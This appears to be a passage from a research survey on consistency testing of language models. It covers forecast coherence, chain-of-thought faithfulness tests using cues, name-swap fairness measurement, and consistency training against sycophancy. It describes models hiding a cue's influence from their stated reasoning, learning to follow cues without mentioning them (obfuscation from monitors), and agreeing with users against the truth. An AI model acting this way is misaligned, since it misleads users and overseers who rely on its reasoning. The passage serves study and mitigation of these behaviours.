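The pair 0.55 and 0.45 scores better than 0.60 and 0.50 in both outcomes. If the sum of two such forecasts differs from 1 by e, correcting each by e/2 improves their combined score by e²/2 in either outcome. So for every incoherent pair, some coherent pair is certain to score better.

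This is compatible with the result that no per-response score rewards consistency as such. Once the outcome is known, the Brier score is a per-response score, because each forecast's grade doesn't depend on the other forecast. The exchange identity therefore still holds. The coherent pairs in the third and fourth rows have the same combined score as the incoherent pairs in the first and last rows, 0.82 if the event happens and 1.22 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the coherent pair 0.50 and 0.50 scores worst of the five.

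The Brier score favours the true probability. If an event has a 60% chance, the best forecasts on average are 0.6 for the event and 0.4 for its negation, which add up to 1 because each is right on its own. The Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, but betting measures don't need an outcome. Paleka and colleagues used this advantage of betting measures to build a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by or in 2028.

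### Do coherent models forecast better?

If more coherent forecasters were also more accurate, coherence could indicate early on which forecasters to trust. Paleka and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Across forecasters, the average betting loss correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the first set and 0.49 on the second. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation on the first set, at 0.92, and a correlation of 0.71 on the second. The correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that failed the check more often tended to be more accurate.

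Some of this reflects general ability. Error rates on part of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was small and excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relation among 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked in separate sessions for the probabilities of 14 linked events about the next day's return. The guaranteed profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

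Even a strong correlation between coherence and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. They also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini linked questions and replaces its answers with the prices a bettor would set. This made it more coherent on the check it was built for, but neither its coherence on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both, its large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

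Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training for accuracy and consistency together. GPT-5.1 with web search first forecasts a question and several linked ones, such as its negation. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises each forecast. The researchers trained this model on a sum of three terms with about equal weights: the Brier score, a penalty for incoherence, and a penalty for moving away from the original forecasts. On 1,587 new questions, the Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and three measures of incoherence fell by 83% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

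The extra forecasts may account for much of the gain in accuracy. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved the Brier score by 6.6%, though it reduced incoherence much less.

Yuan and colleagues also warn against simply moving forecasts to the nearest coherent values. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, and the nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the adjustment makes the correct 40% forecast wrong. Individual forecasts can get worse in this way, but the total squared distance from the truth can never rise, for the same geometric reason as in the Brier example. Here it falls from 0.04 to 0.025. In Yuan and colleagues' own test, this method improved the Brier score by 2.8%.

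The guarantee covers only squared error. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applied a similar correction to a model's confidence in factual statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of statements and negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

Another remedy is to ask the linked questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. This may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent across the listed outcomes of a single event. Asking the questions together doesn't help users who ask them in separate conversations, and those users' prompts will also contain irrelevant details. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some irrelevant notes increased its incoherence about tenfold.

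### Do stated reasons predict behaviour?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to find out why a model behaved as it did, which works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Contradictory answers can be a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Each justification may look sound on its own, so the problem may be visible only when the two are compared.

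A common test of faithfulness is counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer, and tries to predict the model's answer to a changed prompt. If the reasoning is faithful, it should help the reader predict correctly.

Suppose a user asking the startup question adds that a professor thinks they should invest. Two imaginary models give the same response, but their responses would differ from each other if the user left out the professor's opinion.

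| Model | Response with the professor's opinion | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | "The odds are decent, so invest." | Invest |
| Swayed | "The odds are decent, so invest." | Don't invest |

The explanation omits a deciding factor for Swayed but not for Steady. Anyone who reads only the first run must judge both the same way and will be wrong about one. An admission wouldn't settle the matter either, because "I'm following the professor, so invest" would be accurate for Swayed and misleading for Steady. A single run can show that an explanation contradicts the answer, but showing that an explanation is faithful takes at least one more run. With sampled answers it takes many more, since a model that recommends investing 70% of the time under both prompts will often give different answers to them by chance.

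In hint experiments, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to one answer. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method, which detects influences the model left out of its reasoning, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Pres and colleagues describe a test that detects stated reasons that made no difference to the answer. Researchers change the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

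Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method. They used questions with two options, so that any change of answer is a move towards the cue or away from it. The method has four steps:

1. Add a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and run the model with and without it.
2. Show another model, the simulator, the run with the cue and have it predict the answer without the cue.
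3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, and try up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Train the model to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the misleading reasoning.

The method rewards honesty about the cue and does not train the model to ignore it. For example, a user asked whether eating her husband's donut was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted her opinion in its reasoning but answered "no" and justified this only by arguing that the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its response to her perspective, and again answered "no".

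Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator detects a cue's influence with

√( share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared ).

A simulator that never reports an influence scores 0, and so does one that always does. Training GPT-OSS-120B raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On the logic questions, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. (Those numbers imply a gain of at least 57 points, so they may not come from the same runs as the averages.)

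Describing the whole test in the prompt helped Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, somewhat, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Rewriting the reasoning did better than reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward. It reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues that the model had not seen in training, it scored 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning.

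The gains did not extend to all kinds of evidence. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried varied counterfactual questions written by a language model, which improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative.

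Passing the test also doesn't show that all of the reasoning is faithful. The simulator only has to predict the other answer, so a sentence admitting the cue's influence can be enough, even if the rest of the reasoning has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Such a sentence may be sufficient for a monitor that looks for one known influence.

### Changing one fact and nothing else

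All these tests assume that one can change a single fact and leave the rest alone, which is hard in ordinary text. If we lower the startup's chance of success to 5%, the reader may wonder why the user is still interested and infer something about the friendship. It is just as hard to remove a stated reason. Suppose a model recommends investing because the odds are 60%. If we delete the odds, the model has to guess them, and if we replace them with 5%, we add a reason against investing. We don't learn from either change what the original reason contributed on its own.

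Hase and Potts avoid this problem in their cue experiments by adding a sentence to an existing question, so removing the sentence restores the original. They also don't have to decide whether a professor's opinion is good evidence, because they test only whether the reasoning reveals the opinion's influence. Their model-written counterfactuals don't have this advantage, since changing "most" to "least" or replacing a mineral mixture with a gas mixture can change what a good answer depends on.

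Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions using data with only a few fields per suspect. For each of 1,560 suspects, they changed the criminal record, for instance from a misdemeanour to a felony, and kept the demographic details the same. A worse record should never help a suspect get bail, and they could check this without knowing how much a felony should matter. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 suspects (5%), refusing bail on the original record and granting it on a worse one.

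A small mistake in a forecasting question can break its intended relation to another question, for example if a supposed negation has a different deadline. Paleka and colleagues calculated the deadlines by rule and had a language model reject questions that did not fit the intended relation. Yuan and colleagues also used a model as a judge, then reviewed 50 approved groups for each of three relations. They found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% for each relation. Andrews and Sarkar defined every event from the same four ranges of returns, so the relations between events hold by construction. This limits their study to forecasts of returns, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other kinds of forecast.

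## Equal treatment of users

Suppose two users, Ashley and Brian, each ask a model for a fairy tale. Ashley gets a story about a princess who waits in a tower for rescue, and Brian gets one about a knight who kills a dragon. Both stories are well written, and a grader who reads them separately gives each 8 out of 10. Only someone who compares them will suspect that the model gave Ashley the passive heroine because of the name.

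One pair of stories isn't enough to confirm that suspicion. A model that chooses between the two stories at random, whatever the user's name, will produce exactly this pair a quarter of the time. Stories should therefore be tested against the requirement of "the same distribution" from the first section rather than "the same answer".

### Three versions of the requirement

Computer scientists defined fairness of this kind for programs that classify people before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a system should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. They assume a distance d(x, x′), between 0 and 1, that measures how much two people differ for that task. If M(x) is the distribution over outcomes that person x faces, individual fairness requires that

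distance between M(x) and M(x′) ≤ d(x, x′).

The distance on the left is the statistical distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. If a model writes the princess story for 70% of Ashleys and 30% of Brians, and the knight story otherwise, the statistical distance is 0.4. The output distributions for two users with the same request should be at distance 0 or close to it, so this model breaks the rule.

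The distance d is hard to choose. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the rule to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but warns that people who count as similar in one context may not in another. The rule also constrains the treatment of dissimilar people very little, and at distance 1 it allows any difference in treatment. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the right distance is often not obvious. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes a proposal by Ilvento that brings in a human arbiter.

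Kusner and colleagues replace the distance with a causal question in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Would this person have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group? In the notation of *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the requirement is

p(ŷ_a(u) | x, a) = p(ŷ_a′(u) | x, a).

Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and x stands for the person's other observed features. The variable u covers background facts that neither the group nor those features cause. To apply the definition, one infers u from what one knows about the person, changes the group, and works out which other features would change as a result.

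Counterfactual fairness can give a different result from editing only the group on a form. Suppose poor schooling lowers the test scores of group B's members by five points, and a college admits everyone who scores at least 72. A student from group B scores 70. If we edit only the group, the score stays at 70 and the college rejects the student either way, so the rule looks fair. But under the causal model, this student would have scored 75 in group A and been admitted, so the rule is counterfactually unfair. A rule that first added five points to group B's scores would be counterfactually fair, as would a rule that rejected everyone, because the definition does not require accurate predictions.

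A third version of equal treatment requires responses to be equally good on average across groups. This resembles statistical parity, which requires that groups receive an outcome at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues consider parity inadequate because a system can satisfy it while treating individuals in blatantly unfair ways. Comparing averages is also a problem for chatbots because groups may ask about different things. Suppose 70% of group 1's questions are about tax and 30% are about travel, while group 2 has the opposite mix. The table shows the quality of two imaginary models' answers out of 10.

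| Model | Group 1, tax | Group 1, travel | Group 2, tax | Group 2, travel | Group 1, average | Group 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Uses the group | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The first model has unequal group averages even though a user's group never affects their answer. The second has equal averages, but changing a user's group changes the quality of every answer by two points.

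Dwork and colleagues give conditions under which individual fairness produces parity. Suppose we can match each member of one group with a member of the other so that paired people are 0.02 apart on average. Individual fairness limits the difference in each pair's chances to the distance between them, so the groups' overall rates can differ by at most two percentage points. If the groups are further apart, individual fairness may allow larger gaps, and the researchers offer methods for enforcing parity while preserving as much individual fairness as possible.

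The three versions also need different evidence. If a model gives each prompt a fixed answer, two runs can expose a breach of individual or counterfactual fairness, although the counterfactual test requires the causal model to construct the second prompt. If the model samples its answers, both requirements compare distributions, so one pair of runs is not enough. Equal average quality depends on the whole population of requests even when the answers are fixed. Like the average response time in the first section, it can be restored after any finite number of bad runs if enough good ones follow.

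### Swapping names in stored chats

It is easy to change a name in a prompt and leave the rest the same. OpenAI did this in a 2024 study of first-person fairness, its term for fairness towards a chatbot's user rather than towards people the user is judging with the chatbot's help. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* summarises the study, which covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and six models.

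ChatGPT can remember a user's name and take it into account when it responds. "First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" tests the effect of this by changing the name in stored chats and generating several new responses. It concentrates on the first message of each chat because later messages react to what the model told the original user and might make no sense after a different reply.

A language model compared the responses and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It also described the differences, such as one group getting more "general and layman-friendly language". Automatic grading reduces the need for people to read private chats. Before publishing the grader's task names, descriptions and percentages, the researchers checked that these were too generic to compromise anyone's privacy.

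The highest rate of gender stereotyping was about 2%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*. Newer models generally did better, although ChatGPT's memory feature seemed to increase the bias. Stereotyping by ethnicity was rarer, at 0.1% to 1% of responses, and was strongest in questions about travel. These models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for learning how to measure the problem than for estimating how common it is today.

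A grader that looks for stereotypes in pairs will find some by chance, as the two fairy tales show. To correct for this, one can subtract the rate of reversed pairs, in which Ashley gets the knight and Brian gets the princess. Suppose the model writes the princess story with probability p for Ashley and q for Brian. The corrected rate is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

If the model chooses at random for everyone, the stereotyped pair and the reversed pair each come up 25% of the time, and the corrected rate is 0. If it chooses one option 70% of the time for Ashley and 30% of the time for Brian, the rates are 49% and 9%, and the corrected rate is 40%.

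The correction has its own weakness, because averaging over prompts cancels out differences in opposite directions. A model that favours the stereotype by 40 points in stories and the reverse by 40 points in career advice averages 0. Results are therefore worth reporting by task as well as overall.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which report on the models' abilities and risks, both include a first-person fairness test. The GPT-5.6 test uses more than 600 conversations in which a user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the responses for harmful differences between male and female names, and OpenAI says that these ratings agree with human ratings.

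The test uses prompts that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. But a factor that fits GPT-4o-mini may not fit a newer model. If some of the prompts were chosen because GPT-4o-mini happened to give a biased reply to them, other models will do better on those prompts even if they are just as biased in general. Dividing by ten would then underestimate their bias. A newer model might also have biases on subjects where GPT-4o-mini had none, and the test would miss them.

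Swapping names tests only some of the ways a chatbot might treat groups differently. OpenAI points out that not everyone shares their name and that other information probably affects responses too. The 2024 study mostly covered English-language chats, common American names and binary gender categories. It also left each user's message unchanged, so it could not detect whether a model gives worse answers to a dialect that one group uses more than another. Testing for that would require rewording messages in the dialect, which again raises the problem of checking that two wordings mean the same thing.

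### How many responses it takes

Low rates are expensive to compare. Suppose a model uses a demeaning stereotype in 2% of its replies to women and 1% of its replies to men. In a sample of 100 replies to each, we would expect two cases and one case, which could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number of replies needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

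Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the true rates are equal, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, n is about 2,300. With p = 0.002 and q = 0.001, it is about 23,500.

Breaking the results down by task requires many more replies. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2% in each of 66 tasks takes about 300,000 replies from a single model. Even if no task had a real difference, testing all 66 at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average, so a fair test would need a stricter threshold and still more replies.

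The comparison needs far fewer replies when the prompts are difficult. If all the stereotyped replies come from an identifiable tenth of the prompts, the rates on those prompts are 20% and 10%, and about 200 replies per group are enough. This is a good reason for OpenAI to choose difficult prompts, even though the result is hard to convert into a rate for ordinary use.

These calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If it also flags 3% of harmless replies in both groups, the measured rates become about 5% and 4%, and the sample needed to tell them apart rises from about 2,300 to about 6,700 per group. A grader that makes more mistakes for one group than for the other is worse, because a larger sample will only make us more confident in a gap that doesn't exist.

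### Closing a gap between groups

After measuring a gap, a developer would naturally try to train the model to remove it. Suppose a model gives simplified explanations in 30% of its replies to women and 20% of its replies to men who ask the same questions. A simple explanation can be as good as a technical one, so a quality score may not favour either.

Scoring each response separately can easily change the gap between how often a model simplifies its replies to women and to men. If each simplified reply to a woman scores −1 and each simplified reply to a man scores +1, training makes them rarer for women and more common for men. The two groups' average scores add up to the men's rate minus the women's rate. The scores stay the same when the gap reaches zero, so they keep pushing the rates in the same directions. The best policy under these scores never simplifies for women and always simplifies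 for men. Reversing the signs produces the opposite extreme.

To make the gap stop at zero, the developer can penalise its square instead. If p and q are the rates of simplified replies to women and men, the penalty is λ(p − q)². At any moment, this acts like a score of −2λ(p − q) for a simplified reply to a woman and +2λ(p − q) for one to a man. The table uses λ = 5.

| Simplified for women | Simplified for men | Gap | Score when the user is a woman | Score when the user is a man |
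|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 27% | 23% | 4 points | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 23% | 27% | −4 points | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The score shrinks as the gap closes and changes sign if training overshoots. Like the pair score, it depends on the policy, so a response has no fixed score.

Training with a fixed score can sometimes reduce the gap to zero if it also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose the penalty strength β is 1, and simplified replies score −0.27 for women and +0.27 for men. A model that starts by simplifying 30% of its replies to women and 20% of its replies to men ends up at about 25% for both. But with the same scores, starting rates of 40% and 20% lead to a gap of nine points, and starting rates of 22% and 20% lead to a gap of seven points in the other direction. The developer has to measure the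 gap to choose the right score, and may have to measure it again whenever another part of training changes the model.

An adaptive score depends on the accuracy of the latest measurement. If both true rates are 25% and the developer estimates them from 100 replies each, the estimated gap will typically be off by about six percentage points. Small samples also distort the squared penalty. With one reply per group, the squared difference is 1 if only one of the replies is simplified and 0 otherwise. This is in effect the agreement reward from an earlier section, which favors certainty. Larger samples reduce the distortion.

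Another risk is that a developer can close a gap in quality by making responses worse for the better-served group. Suppose responses to women average 8 out of 10 for quality, responses to men average 9, and the two groups are the same size. Training maximises average quality minus λ times the squared gap. Lowering the men's average to 8 reduces average quality by half a point but removes a penalty of λ, so it improves the training objective whenever λ is more than 0.5. Raising the women's average to 9 would be better under any λ, but it may be much harder for the model to learn. A developer should therefore check that a smaller gap didn't come from worse answers.

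### Differences that users are owed

Equal treatment can require taking into account who the user is. A user's nationality is irrelevant when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, but it can decide whether they need a visa to visit Japan. A model that gave every nationality the same visa advice would be consistent but often wrong. Similarly, a good answer about cancer screening depends on which organs the user has. Prabhune and colleagues exempted such questions from their training for this reason.

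Wang and colleagues (2025) built the Difference-Awareness benchmark to cover cases where a model should distinguish between groups. It has a descriptive part, based on facts, and a normative part, based on values. Visa rules are a descriptive case, because one can look up the right answer. A normative case might be whether a joke about a group is more acceptable from a member of that group. People disagree about such normative questions, so anyone who builds a benchmark for them has to choose whose view to use of which differences in treatment are right.

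A test of equal treatment needs both pairs of inputs for which the model's output should stay the same and pairs for which it should change in a specific way.

| Model | Spreadsheet help | Visa advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always ignores nationality | same quality, as it should be | same advice, often wrong |
| Always adapts to nationality | quality varies without reason | advice varies, as it should |
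| Adapts only where it matters | same quality, as it should be | advice varies, as it should |

If we test only with spreadsheet questions, we can't distinguish the first model from the third. A developer who trained only on those questions might produce the first.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) evaluated eight open models on Difference-Awareness and two other fairness benchmarks. It argues that how a test displays its answer options is arbitrary and can affect the scores. Because there are ten interchangeable ways to display the options but only one way to leave them out, the researchers left them out and asked each model to give its reasons before its answer. They report that the models' behaviour under this format, including how firmly a model held its position, was stable across the three benchmarks. A multiple-choice fairness score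 can therefore lack the invariance discussed under paraphrase, and a low score may partly reflect the format.

Personalisation is harder to judge than visa rules, because a name can be real but weak evidence of what someone wants. Suppose 60% of Ashleys and 30% of Brians would prefer a story about a princess, everyone else would prefer one about a knight, and the two names are equally common. If the model writes the princess story for Ashleys and the knight story for Brians, 65% of users get the story they prefer. If it ignores names, it can satisfy at most 55%, by writing the knight story for everyone.

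A per-response score based on user ratings would reward the model for choosing stories based on the user's name, even though no rater asked for a stereotype. The highest-rated policy gives every Ashley the princess, including the 40% who would rather have the dragon. Defenders of personalisation can fairly reply that the alternative gives the knight to the 60% of Ashleys who wanted the princess. In this case, the model could avoid the dilemma by asking what kind of story the user likes. The two requests would then differ in the users' stated preferences, so the requirement would not apply to them.

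Pres and colleagues list adapting too much to individual users among the failures that consistency training might correct. But they also suggest that a different relation between responses could express pluralistic alignment, the aim of having a model serve people with differing values. The designer still has to decide which requirement applies to a given pair of prompts.

### Can one change only the user's group?

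Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that one can change a person's race or gender and hold everything else about them fixed, because social categories are closely tied to schooling, neighbourhood, income and how other people have treated someone. Holding all of these constant may remove most of what belonging to the category involves. If we let them change, we have to decide which ones and by how much. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies this criticism to counterfactual fairness and argues that we must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

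The choice can change the verdict, as the college example shows. The admission rule was unfair to the student with 70 points because we assumed that schooling had lowered their score by five. If we assume that it lowered their score by one, the same student would have scored 71 in group A and still been rejected, so the same rule would be fair to them.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the causal approach because it makes explicit the assumptions behind our intuitions about fairness. It adds that ignoring the actual causes in the data can lead to misleading and undesirable results. In the college example, people who disagree about the verdict can see that they disagree about the five points and look for evidence on the effects of schooling. A rule that compares only scores also relies on an assumption about that effect, because it leaves the effect out. This defense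 is a good answer to the charge that the assumptions are arbitrary. It is weaker against the claim that no evidence could tell us what someone would be like with a different race, since that question may have no definite answer.

Name-swap tests avoid much of this dispute because they measure only whether a name affects the model's responses. A tester can change "Brian" to "Ashley" in a prompt and compare the responses without any theory of what gender is.

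Names can suggest age, religion and ethnicity as well as gender, so a difference between the answers given to Brian and Ashley might come from the ages the model associates with those names. Using many names from each group helps, but only if the other associations vary within each group and are balanced between groups. If most of the women's names in the test suggest younger people, adding more names of the same kind won't separate gender from age. The cause may not matter much to a user who gets a worse answer, because a difference in quality due to assumed age is no easier to justify than one due to assumed gender. It matters more to a developer, because training the model to treat men and women alike might leave the age bias in place.

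## Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Suppose a model answers 4 when a user asks for 2 + 2, but answers 5 when the user adds "I like 5, but what do you think?" A grader with an answer key would mark the second answer wrong, but only a comparison with the first suggests that the user's opinion caused the mistake, rather than bad arithmetic.

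If we treat the user's opinion as the secret and the question as the public input, sycophancy is a failure of noninterference. The model should give the same answer with and without the opinion or, if it samples, the same distribution over answers. Researchers call the prompt without the opinion the clean prompt. The opinion is a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, though a user's opinion can sometimes be valid evidence. Consistency training tries to make the model respond to the cued prompt as it responds to the clean one.

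### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its response.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the cued prompt.

If x is the clean prompt, x′ the cued prompt and p₀ the model's policy before training, BCT minimises

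−log p(y | x′), where y is a response drawn from p₀(y | x).

This loss scores each response separately. Suppose the untrained model answers A to the clean prompt and B to the cued prompt, a policy we write as AB. BCT in effect scores A as 1 and B as 0 on the cued prompt, and doesn't score the clean prompt. AA and BA then have a value of 1, and AB and BB have a value of 0. The exchange identity still holds, and BB gets no credit for being consistent. But the model starts at AB, so if its clean answer doesn't change, it can improve only by moving to AA. BCT therefore rewards one particular consistent policy, the one that gives the untrained model's clean answer to both prompts.

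The same holds for a model that samples its responses. With enough recorded responses, the loss is lowest when p(y | x′) = p₀(y | x) for every response y. A model that chose B 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% of the time on the cued prompt would then choose it 5% of the time on both. BCT doesn't require correct answers, but if the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, BCT trains it to give the same wrong answer when a user disagrees.

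### Copying activations and attention

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) proposed matching the model's internal state instead of its words. A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer uses this list to compute what it adds to it. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average squared distance between these numbers on the cued prompt and the numbers the model produced on the clean prompt before this training.

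Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that this could work by overwriting the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When they replaced the cued prompt's activations with the clean prompt's at every layer, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they replaced them at a single layer, the model avoided it only 65% of the time.

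Matching every token position made training unstable, so ACT compares only the ending that both prompts share. This ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but little more than the formatting that closes the user's message if the cue comes last.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues added attention consistency training, or AttCT, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. For the text that both prompts share, AttCT trains the model to bring its attention weights closer to the original model's weights on the clean prompt. It trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, so switching off the adapter restores the original model for comparison.

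### Matching how often the model agrees

BCT also trains the model not to mention the user's opinion, because its training responses were recorded on clean prompts, which contain no opinion. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worried in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model might learn to stop mentioning a cue while still following it, which would make its reasoning less faithful. Their method, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), constrains only how often the model gives the cued answer.

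RMCT samples many responses to each prompt, 128 in their experiments. Let p be the share of responses to the cued prompt that give the cued answer, and let q be the share of responses to the clean prompt that give that same answer. Each response to the cued prompt gets the reward

−(p − q) · (T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

| Cued answer, cued prompt | Cued answer, clean prompt | Reward for the cued answer | Reward for any other answer |
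|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 20% | 5% | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | +0.029 | −0.001 |

The difference between the two rewards is always q − p, so this is another form of the last section's squared penalty on a gap. Unlike BCT's target, the reward changes as the policy changes. It is also zero for a model that answers D to every question, since the cue doesn't change that model's answers.

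Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, attributed to someone else. They then tested the models on very hard questions with this cue and five others, such as a suggested answer or a series of wrongly answered examples. BCT did better on the training cue. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only RMCT produced a significant average improvement for GPT-OSS. BCT made GPT-OSS much worse at resisting one of these cues, a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply.

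They sampled one response to each version of a question and counted a switch towards the cue whenever the cued answer appeared only with the cue. Some of these switches happen by chance, but chance produces about as many switches away from the cue, where the cued answer appears only without it, as with the reversed pairs of fairy tales in the last section. Switches away were much rarer, so chance can't explain most of the effect.

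Among responses that switched towards the cue, BCT made mentioning the cue much less common, both for the training cue and on average for the others. RMCT significantly reduced mentions of the training cue for GPT-OSS, but did not significantly reduce mentions of any other cue. The measure counted even oblique references that someone monitoring the model might miss.

RMCT needed only 64 questions, while BCT had no significant effect with fewer than about 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of a question, so 64 questions required 16,384 responses.

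### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took training questions from three sets of multiple-choice and reasoning problems and added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU questions with and without such statements.

They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the cued prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on the clean questions.

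| Model | Before | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
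| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT made every model more resistant to sycophancy and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Training on the old answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to use the model's own answers instead. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

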